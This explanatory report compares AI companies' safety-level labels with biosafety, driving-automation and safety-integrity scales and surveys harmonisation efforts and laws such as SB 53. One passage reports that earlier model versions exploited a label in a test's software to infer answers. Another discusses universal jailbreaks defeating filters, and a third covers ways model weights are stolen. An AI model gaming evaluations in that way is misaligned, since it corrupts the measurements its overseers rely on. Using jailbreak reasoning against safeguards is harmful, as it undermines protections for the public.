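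The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how much a label can depend on the meaning of one word. The definition of Critical refers to attacks on "hardened" systems, which have strong defences. In OpenAI's own test, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The testers may have used different targets or given the model different amounts of time, but another company could have seen the same results and hesitated to call the model Critical.

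Astra stayed at High in biology. OpenAI's tests for the Critical level included predicting how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve. Astra's error score was 13.13, and the threshold for concern was 9.40 or less. OpenAI set that threshold with help from 14 outside experts and described it as preliminary. In an older test, Astra scored 0% at picking out proteins that would bind to a target, against a threshold of 30%. OpenAI retired this test partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test's software that each question had only one right answer.

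Notebookcheck, a technology site, wrote that Astra's biological and chemical risk "thankfully" remained at the lower High level. Fourteen months earlier, Fortune had used the same label to warn that a product might help people build a biological weapon. The definition of High had not changed, but High had become the lower of two labels in use, and it looked reassuring next to Critical.

Astra's Critical rating also has no equivalent in Anthropic's system, because cyberattacks do not trigger ASL-3. A comparison based on ASLs would therefore leave out the danger that OpenAI considered most important. Google DeepMind has critical levels for cyberattacks, so a comparison with its models is possible in principle.

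### How outsiders compare companies

Analysts can compare models by their benchmark results instead of their safety levels. Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an article for the analyst firm Futurum, reported that Astra had crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold. But in his introduction he used OpenAI's benchmark results to compare it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Benchmarks put all three models on the same scale, although a developer chooses which ones to publish.

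Outside testers can avoid that problem by running their own tests. SecureBio gave Astra the practical virology test that Anthropic had used for Opus 4, on which human experts average 22.1%. Astra scored 57.8% on the questions it did not refuse, the highest result SecureBio had seen. Anyone can compare this score with another company's result on the same test without knowing what High or ASL-3 means. But the score doesn't measure the safeguards on the released product, because SecureBio tested Astra with OpenAI's safety classifiers switched off to measure the model's full ability.

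Most independent reviewers compare the companies' policies instead of their models. METR breaks twelve policies into common elements, starting with the abilities that call for new protections, and examines how the policies handle each. This makes it possible to compare policies that use different terms, but it doesn't establish whether a model that one company rates High is as dangerous as one that another company places under ASL-3.

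Other reviewers have graded the frameworks, and Pistillo cites two assessments from 2024, one by the Future of Life Institute and one by Alaga and colleagues, that gave them low grades. He also cites Campos and colleagues, who found that the frameworks departed significantly from normal risk management practice. He points out that some developers had made no commitments that could be compared. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that the leading developers had fuller frameworks, but that gaps remained.

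Grades like these measure how seriously a company manages its risks, which the labels leave out. A company with a vague threshold can keep its models below it and look safe to anyone who reads only the labels, but a reviewer would mark the company down for the vagueness. A company's grade can't replace a model's status, though, because a well-run company can still release a very dangerous model. A customer choosing between two products needs to know both the company's grade and the model's status.

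The GovAI review of Google DeepMind's framework uses a more detailed method. The reviewer welcomed the tracked levels and the higher security standard, then compared the framework with other companies' commitments. Anthropic, for example, had committed to seek outside review of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances, while Google DeepMind wrote only that it would involve outsiders "as needed". Readers can see from this which company has accepted more scrutiny without first deciding whether ASL-3 is the same as a Critical Capability Level.

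## How do named levels work in laboratories, cars and industrial safety?

Biologists, car makers and industrial safety engineers all use numbered levels, with mixed success. An engineer who reads that a shutdown system meets "SIL 2" can work out roughly how often it should fail, but a car buyer who hears "Level 2" may not know whether the car drives itself. The scales differ in who checks that a level applies and in how much training their users have.

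### Biosafety levels

A biosafety level (BSL) describes a laboratory's protections, including its building, equipment and working practices. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, outlines the four levels in the American manual. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

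| Level | Work it is meant for | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Organisms not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Gloves, hand-washing, a safety manual |
| BSL-2 | Organisms that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limited access; a safety cabinet for work that may splash or create a fine spray |
| BSL-3 | Organisms that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows into the laboratory, annual tests of the facility |
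| BSL-4 | Organisms that often kill and have no vaccine or treatment | Airlocks, a sealed inner shell, suits with their own air supply, a shower on the way out |

A separate scale sorts the organisms themselves into risk groups, also numbered 1 to 4. Group 4 organisms are likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment. The two scales are easy to confuse, but the right biosafety level depends on both the organism's risk group and what people do with it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, people ran rapid tests outside laboratories, while scientists who grew the virus needed much stronger protections (World Health Organization [WHO], 2021).

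WHO had published an international manual using both scales since 1983. In the foreword to the *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), WHO concluded that using both had led to the "misconception" that an organism's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. The new edition instead describes core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment measures, which each laboratory chooses after assessing its own work. WHO also wanted to let poorer laboratories spend their money where it would reduce risk most.

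Anthropic's labels could cause the same confusion. The company called its capability threshold CBRN-3 and its safeguards ASL-3, so a reader could easily mistake the two for one scale. Anthropic separated the danger from the protections on paper in October 2024, but WHO's experience suggests that this does not stop people from merging them.

### Who gives biosafety levels their force?

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) maintain the definitions of biosafety levels. They first published their manual in 1984, and more than 200 people contributed to the current sixth edition. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is an advisory document and, according to its foreword, "not intended to be a regulatory document".

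Other rules give the manual much of its influence. A federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 73.12 Biosafety*, requires laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms and toxins to have a written biosafety plan, and they should consider the manual when they write it. An institution that breaks NIH's rules on genetic research can lose its grant, according to the agency's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, and the rules also cover its privately funded projects. A committee at each institution must approve the containment level for many of these experiments.

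Under the current rules, that committee needs NIH's approval before it lowers the containment level for any project, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of its current and proposed policies. But Anthropic could have moved Claude Opus 4 down to ASL-2 on its own authority.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a broader policy in August 2026 and was open for comments until 19 October. Institutions would have to notify NIH of any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4 within 24 hours or as soon as they learned of it, send a full report within 30 days, and later post the report online. An institution with laboratories at these levels would also need a biological safety officer to inspect them. The level would therefore determine what the institution must tell the public as well as how it builds the laboratory. NIH also asked whether risk groups were still a useful starting point for assessing genetically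 modified organisms.

Britain ties the two scales together more closely. Under *The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002*, work with a Group 3 organism normally requires at least containment level 3, the British counterpart of BSL-3, though the workplace safety regulator, HSE, can approve exceptions. *The Approved List of biological agents* (HSE, 2021) put the COVID-19 virus in Group 3 but allowed some work with it at level 2. That was the only change in the new edition, so laboratory managers could see exactly what was different. Britain has since moved the virus to Group 2.

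The British regulations also contain a close parallel to Anthropic's reason for applying ASL-3 to Opus 4. An employer who cannot reach a conclusive assessment but is concerned that the work may seriously endanger employees' health must use at least level 3. An employer who is unsure which of two groups an unclassified organism belongs to must choose the higher one. A British laboratory may therefore be at level 3 because the risk is uncertain, as a model may be under ASL-3. The law requires this precaution in laboratories, whereas Anthropic wrote its own rule.

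### What does BSL-3 leave out?

Biologists around the world use the term BSL-3, but two laboratories with that label may protect people very differently. *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories*, which covered 18 European countries in 2016 and 2017, found that BSL-3 laboratories in the same country managed risk in considerably different ways, perhaps differing as much as laboratories in different countries. Pastorino, de Lamballerie and Charrel (2017), in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in European Containment Level 3 Laboratories*, attributed much of the variation to European legislation that was often too vague to produce common practice.

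Nobody knows how many BSL-4 laboratories exist. In *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026) cite counts ranging from 43 to 110. They found no binding international oversight and no complete register, and they call for an independent international body to audit laboratories. Many countries do not require certification to ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risk.

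The label also cannot guarantee that staff follow the rules, although outsiders can learn from it which protections a laboratory should have. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, which attributed 69.3% of them to procedural errors. In Singapore in 2003, somebody at a BSL-3 laboratory contaminated a sample of West Nile virus with the SARS virus, and SARS escaped. Investigators found poor records, malfunctioning equipment and poorly trained staff.

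### What did Anthropic copy?

Anthropic modelled its levels on biosafety levels in 2023, copying the numbering and the way each level builds on the one below. But it did not give an outside body control over the definitions or a say in reducing protections.

ASL-3 also became less like BSL-3 in 2024, when Anthropic moved from detailed requirements to broad outcomes. An inspector can check whether a BSL-3 laboratory has two doors and which way its air flows, but ASL-3 now gives outsiders fewer such details to check. Biosafety involves a similar trade-off between detail and flexibility. WHO chose flexibility in 2020, and a laboratory that follows its advice can no longer summarise its protections in one number.

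Biosafety levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) also differ in purpose. The WHO defines biosafety as preventing accidental exposure to dangerous organisms or their accidental release. It calls the prevention of theft and misuse "biosecurity", and the two halves of ASL-3 serve that purpose. Anthropic therefore named its levels after a system for preventing accidents but used them mainly to guard against people who intend harm.

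### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels that describe how a person and a car share the work of driving.

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency |
| 1 | The person, while the car helps with either steering or speed |
| 2 | The person, who must keep watching the road while the car handles both steering and speed |
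| 3 | The car, in certain conditions, but the person must take over when it asks |
| 4 | The car, in certain conditions, and it can reach a safe stop without help |
| 5 | The car, wherever a person could drive |

The most important boundary for a driver is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road and brake if the car does not react to a stopped lorry, even when the car has stayed in its lane and kept its distance for an hour and seems to be driving itself. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching the road until the car signals the driver to take over.

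A higher level does not mean a safer car. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that cars at any level may have features that help avoid crashes. A Level 2 car with excellent emergency braking could be safer than a badly designed Level 3 car. Treating ASLs as grades of danger is a similar mistake.

SAE first issued the definitions in January 2014. To reduce the confusion, it revised them in April 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), partly to address "frequently misunderstood concepts", according to the introduction quoted in Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). Levels 1 and 2 became "driver support systems", and only Levels 3 to 5 count as "automated driving systems", as Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation*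 (2021) reported. The revision also clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4, as SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) explains. SAE and ISO still thought people misunderstood parts of the scale seven years after the first edition, so publishing a careful definition had not been enough.

Car companies' product names can add to the confusion. For years, Tesla sold a Level 2 system as "Full Self-Driving", a phrase that sounds like Level 5, before adding "Supervised". Other companies advertise "Level 2+", which is not one of SAE's levels. The plus sign makes a system sound partway to Level 3, even though the driver must still watch the road.

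Manufacturers assign SAE levels themselves, according to what they designed a system to do. SAE does not test cars or approve product names. Engineers and lawyers can download the standard for free, but most buyers will see the advertisement first. An AI company could similarly stretch a level by advertising a model as having "ASL-3 protection" to customers worried about fraud or privacy, although the safeguards cover neither.

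### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how reliably a safety system does its job, such as cutting off the fuel when a boiler overheats. The International Electrotechnical Commission sets out the levels in its standard IEC 61508. Unlike ASLs, SILs are defined numerically. The bands below, from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, apply to systems that act only when something goes wrong. The last column multiplies each band by 1,000.

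| Level | Chance of failure each time the system is needed | Expected failures if needed 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Suppose a chemical company has 100 reactors, and the pressure in each one becomes dangerous once a year. Over ten years, the company will need its pressure-relief systems 1,000 times. If they meet SIL 2, it should expect between one and ten failures. If a single failure could kill somebody, the company may decide this is too many and pay for SIL 3, which reduces the expected number to at most one.

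The level depends on maintenance as well as design. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of training slides, explains that the chance of failure is an average over time that takes account of regular testing. For example, a valve might stick once in 100 years on average, with nobody noticing until the next test. If staff test it every year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the chance that it is stuck at any given moment is about 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, which is within SIL 2. If they test it every four years, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for about two years on average, and the chance rises to about 0.01 × 2, or 0.02, which meets only SIL 1.

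Even with these levels, an engineer has to know which kind of system the label describes. For systems that work continuously, the bands give the chance of failure per hour. Engineers Ireland puts SIL 1 at between one in a million and one in 100,000 per hour, or about one failure every 11 to 114 years.

The calculation also covers only random hardware failures, such as a worn part. It leaves out programming errors, which cause the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. For these errors, the standard relies on requirements for design, testing and quality control, so assessors still have to use judgement.

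IEC 61508 calls for an assessment by people independent of the designers, with more independence required at higher levels. A colleague from outside the project may be enough at the lowest level, while SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. The commission that publishes the standard does not certify products. Manufacturers often hire specialist certification companies so that customers do not each have to repeat the assessment.

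### When does a scale become a common language?

| Scale | What the number describes | Who maintains it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL, in the United States | Protections in a laboratory | CDC and NIH | The institution's committee, and NIH for some decisions |
| SAE level | How a person and a car share the driving | SAE and ISO | Nobody, under the standard itself |
| SIL | Reliability of a safety system | International Electrotechnical Commission | Assessors independent of the designers |
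| ASL | Protections around a model | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic |

Laboratories, car makers and chemical companies all use definitions that someone else maintains. This matters most when a definition becomes inconvenient. If a chemical company's valve falls short of SIL 2, the company can improve the valve or test it more often, but it cannot redefine SIL 2. Anthropic sets its own definition of ASL-3, and changed it eight days before first applying the label.

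The definitions are also public and dated. Unlike the label "ASL-3", the name of SAE's standard includes a date, so "J3016_202104" means the April 2021 edition. Two lawyers who disagree about Level 3 can therefore make sure they are using the same text.

The levels of driving automation have an outside custodian and a dated definition, but these were not enough, and the levels lack an outside check. Safety integrity levels have an outside check, and American biosafety levels have a partial one backed by money. A check makes it harder to claim a level without earning it and gives people who have never read the definition a reason to trust the label.

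Biosafety levels and safety integrity levels (SILs) are used mainly by professionals whose jobs require them to learn what the numbers mean. Driving levels reach millions of people without that training, and ASLs reach the public through news reports. A company's engineers and a specialist regulator might learn to use ASLs as precisely as engineers use SILs, while newspaper readers continue to misunderstand them.

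### Where is the comparison with AI weak?

The older scales draw on long records of accidents and failures. In 1949, Sulkin and Pike surveyed about 5,000 laboratories and found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, according to Garbuglia and colleagues. By 1976, Pike had counted 3,921 infections. Engineers can likewise count how often valves stick. ASL-3 is meant to prevent catastrophes that have never happened, so nobody can use past cases to work out how much protection is enough.

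AI also changes faster than standards bodies usually work. WHO took five years to prepare its latest biosafety manual, and the American manual has had six editions since 1984. In less than three years, Anthropic created its levels, applied ASL-3 for the first time and stopped planning for ASL-4. An outside custodian working at WHO's pace would still have been writing its first edition. A faster custodian would probably need help from the companies, which know the most about their own models, and relying on them would make it less independent.

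NIH's power over laboratories is also hard to reproduce. NIH can withhold money from institutions that depend on it, but the leading AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers. A custodian for AI terms would need some other source of influence, such as a law or a large customer that insisted on the standard.

Safety integrity levels, which have the clearest numbers, may be the hardest to copy. A valve sticks regardless of how much damage that will do, but a person trying to misuse a model can keep looking for a weakness. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, which would put it on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If the misses were independent, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In practice they are not independent, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse and share it,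 and the filter may then fail nearly every time until the company fixes it.

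## What has been done to agree on common terms?

Companies and governments have agreed on much of what a frontier safety framework should contain and on some methods for testing models. They have not agreed on names for levels of danger or on how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. The closest thing to a shared scale comes from RAND, an outside research organisation, and covers only the theft of model weights.

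### The Seoul commitments

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 agreed on a structure for their frameworks. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. It would explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme, it would not develop or release the model.

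The companies did not agree on any names or units. Each could base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, its safeguards or how people would use it, as long as someone could assess whether a model had crossed them. Anthropic's capability thresholds and Meta's ratings of the danger remaining in a planned release both qualify. Two companies can therefore keep the same promise and still publish labels that nobody can compare directly. The EU's Code of Practice, which METR quotes, likewise requires measurable risk tiers but lets each company define them.

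Most of the signatories published a framework. METR's December 2025 list includes ten of the original sixteen. The six not listed are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state groups to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. The signatories did not settle how much help would be too much, and in late 2026 the companies' frameworks still contain their own thresholds.

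The governments also backed further editions of what became the *International AI Safety Report* to give policymakers a shared scientific understanding of the risks. Such a report can give officials common words for the dangers, but they still need each company's policy to find out which threshold a model has crossed.

### METR's common elements

METR found nine common elements across twelve existing company policies. All twelve cover safeguards on released models, accountability and future updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine contain capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, so outsiders have no level to compare with those of other companies.

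Policies can share an element, such as capability thresholds, but define it very differently. xAI will release a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. METR counts this as a capability threshold, along with Anthropic's CBRN-3, which has no number in it.

The wordings differ more for AI that automates AI research than for biological weapons, where six companies' thresholds were close. OpenAI's Critical level applies if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the speed of progress, so a year at twice the speed might meet its test but would fall short of OpenAI's fivefold increase. Both companies also have a second test, based on whether AI can do the work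 of human researchers, so OpenAI might still conclude that a model had crossed its threshold.

METR's comparison shows these differences, but no company has to do anything about them. *Published company policies*, METR's index of the documents, says that listing a policy is not an endorsement and that METR's own sample frameworks are only illustrations. The comparison also goes out of date quickly. The December 2025 edition describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced two months later.

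### The Frontier Model Forum's vocabulary

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has tried to harmonize the frameworks more directly. When it introduced a series of technical reports in 2025, it argued that common practices would clarify what counts as adequate safety and let people compare companies' assurances.

In one of those reports, on risk taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum separates "enabling capability thresholds" from "acceptable training or deployment thresholds", a distinction that would remove much of the confusion around ASL-3. A model crosses the first kind if its abilities could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards. The second kind determines whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to go ahead. For Claude Opus 4, the first question was whether the model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, and the second was whether Anthropic's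 classifiers and security would prevent that. A journalist using these terms could have reported that Anthropic was unsure about the first and satisfied about the second, neither of which was clear from the label "Level 3".

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from December 2024, also proposed common names for tests. A "maximal capability evaluation" measures the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. A "safeguard evaluation" measures what users can still get from the model afterwards. Trials like Anthropic's planning trial are "uplift studies". In these terms, SecureBio's virology test of GPT-6 Astra was a maximal capability evaluation.

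The Frontier Model Forum's members have been slow to adopt a common vocabulary for levels. Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework in April 2026, and OpenAI introduced its Tiers 1 to 3 a month later. The Forum had planned further reports on safeguards and third-party assessments, but in August 2026 the newest publication on its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page was still the June 2025 risk taxonomy, though the list may be incomplete.

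### Common methods for government testers

Government institutes have concentrated on how to test models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the UK as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

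The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance on best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It covers tests that a computer marks, often using another language model. It advises testers to mark every model's answers by the same criteria but not to insist on the same prompts. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, so testers who want to measure the most each model can do may have to adapt the wording. They should record each change and its effect on the results.

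This should make scores from different institutes easier to compare. But the network's guidance does not cover the interpretation of results, uplift studies, expert assessments, attempts to break safeguards, or tests of AI agents. Anthropic had relied heavily on an uplift trial and expert judgement when it decided it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Two institutes could follow the guidance, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model needed stronger protections.

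The guidance builds on a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. In February, shortly after opening that draft for public comment, NIST (2026) reported a "preliminary consensus" among the network's members. The two documents also use different terms for getting a model to show its full abilities, which the network calls "capability elicitation" and NIST calls "performance optimisation".

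The network plans to work on tests of AI agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members are also discussing how much evaluators should publish. Canada's institute favours openness about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. Outsiders could then compare many tests but not repeat all of them.

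### RAND's security levels

RAND (2024) set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in a report on protecting model weights, to give AI developers and policymakers a "shared language" for security. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop and includes all the protections of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of protections |
|---|---|---|
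| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or not aiming at this company in particular | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access; an insider-threat programme |
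| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks for training and research |

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and a military takeover. They then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A defence against a method belongs at the lowest level whose attackers could use that method. Eight of the methods are probably beyond anyone except states and similarly capable groups, so a company that wants only SL3 does not need defences designed to stop those methods.

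Several developers have used RAND's scale. Google DeepMind bases its recommended security on it, and Magic, which develops coding models, promised measures based on RAND's recommendations. Anthropic now cites SL4 in its advice to the industry. Microsoft's framework calls for protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" for models it rates High, which is close to RAND's definition of SL3.

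RAND's levels are easy to share because companies can use them without agreeing about the dangers of AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may judge a model differently, but they face the same criminal gangs and intelligence agencies. A legislator also doesn't need to learn how Anthropic measures uplift to understand the question of whether a gang could steal a model. A company can adopt RAND's scale without promoting a competitor's label.

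A level can also keep its meaning while the protections it requires change. If hackers invent a new technique, a company may need better defences to remain at RAND's SL3, but SL3 still refers to the same kinds of attacker. With ASL-3, Anthropic kept the name but shortened the list of attackers. From May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard excluded employees with access to the weights, whereas SL3 covers disgruntled employees. The two standards covered many of the same outside attackers, but anyone who assumed that the shared number meant equal security would have been wrong about insiders.

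Other companies have modified RAND's scale or reused its numbers. Google DeepMind's "Security Level 2+" is not on that scale, just as the car makers' "Level 2+" is not on the official scale for driving automation. G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, has four security levels of its own. Its Security Level 3 is meant to resist determined thieves with support from a state, while RAND's SL3 is meant to resist criminals and insiders. A customer who assumed the two levels were equivalent would underestimate the security G42 had promised.

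RAND does not certify companies, and it described its lists of protections as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts agreed less about state attackers than about weaker ones, so the judgements behind SL4 and SL5 are less reliable. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but noted that this information was not public. Outsiders can use RAND's scale to express such an estimate but cannot confirm it without access to the company.

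In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for reaching the top level of RAND's scale. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet provide such protection for a model connected to the internet, and that developing the necessary measures might take five years. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposed five "insight security levels" (ISLs) for protecting the techniques that companies use to build models. These techniques need different protections from weights because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. The new scale fills a gap, but readers now have to distinguish ISL-3 from SL3 and ASL-3.

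### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Since February 2026, Anthropic has tried to harmonize what companies must prove rather than the levels they use. Its policy recommends, for example, that any developer whose model reaches the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons make "a strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing its weights. The developer decides which tests and safeguards to use, though Anthropic expects safeguards that users cannot reliably bypass.

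With this approach, companies that use different safeguards can answer the same question, and nobody has to rewrite the recommendation when someone invents a better filter. But the companies also have to agree on what makes an argument strong. Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours attacking a filter without finding a universal jailbreak. One company might consider this strong evidence, while another might ask for a much larger test because thousands of people will attack the filter for months after release.

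Anthropic warns that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. If national regulators do this, Anthropic wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence so that they do not compete to be the most lenient. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments voluntarily in the meantime.

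Anthropic promises to choose outside reviewers for its Risk Reports who have no financial interest in the company, and to let them publish their disagreements. Such a review could expose a weak argument by Anthropic, but it would not oblige OpenAI or Google DeepMind to meet the same standard.

### Should companies harmonize their terms now?

One of Anthropic's promises gives it a practical reason to want a common standard. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with "highly capable" models can make strong arguments for safety, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay its own models if necessary. This requires it to judge how safe its competitors are. If each company uses its own tests and definitions, Anthropic may never be confident that the condition has been met, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it should have acted.

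RAND argues that without a common reference, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. That may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but not when the theft of a model could endanger the public. Waiting also makes existing labels harder to replace, because companies build them into more policies, legal documents and internal procedures each year.

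The main argument for waiting is that some definitions are not ready. Anthropic introduced its current test for automated AI research in February 2026, revised it in April and again in July, explaining that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". If the whole industry had adopted the February wording, every company would have had to change its policy twice or keep a definition that Anthropic had rejected.

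Companies might also agree on the weakest wording. If Amazon insisted on the word "reliably" from its biological threshold, for example, the other five members of the Frontier Model Forum could accept it, relax their own policies and still truthfully say they met the industry standard. The Seoul commitments avoided this problem by not setting common thresholds, but this made companies' thresholds hard to compare. A common definition would be safer if companies treated it as a minimum and kept any stricter rules they already had.

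Who writes the definitions also matters. The companies know their models best, but they also benefit from thresholds that their models do not cross. The Frontier Model Forum itself says decisions about acceptable risk need public debate and cannot be left to developers. RAND is more independent, although 14 of the 32 experts it interviewed worked at leading AI companies. Governments have interests too, and NIST said its AI centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network.

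These objections are strongest for thresholds, which depend on a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, and much weaker for security levels and the names of tests. A company could publish the RAND level it believes its security meets, and the year of the tools it uses as a baseline for uplift, without changing its thresholds or waiting for competitors to agree.

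## Do laws and regulators rely on the companies' levels?

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act mentions ASL-3, High or any other company label, and the European Union's Code of Practice calls for each company to design its own risk tiers. A label can still acquire legal force under these rules, because developers are expected to publish a framework and follow it, and the framework defines the label. Safety levels had no visible role when US federal officials restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

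### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies in response, how it protects model weights and how it uses outside assessors. The law allows "multiple-tiered thresholds" but does not require them, so a company can use a numbered scale like Anthropic's or a single threshold.

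SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Each company decides for itself how capable a model must be to pose such a risk. Legislators wrote in their findings that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent enough and that the public needed "standardized" reporting. But because companies choose their own thresholds, they can all obey SB 53 and still publish results that can't be compared.

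A common scale could enter the law through another clause, which requires each framework to explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body published AI safety levels, every large developer in California would have to say how it had taken them into account.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same words about tiered thresholds as California's SB 53. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules and ask companies to publish more. The office could, for example, require a company to say which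 version of its framework a label refers to. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar general power.

In both states, the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and probably less than it would lose from bad publicity.

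### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties, but companies may use other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping the systemic risks from their models acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

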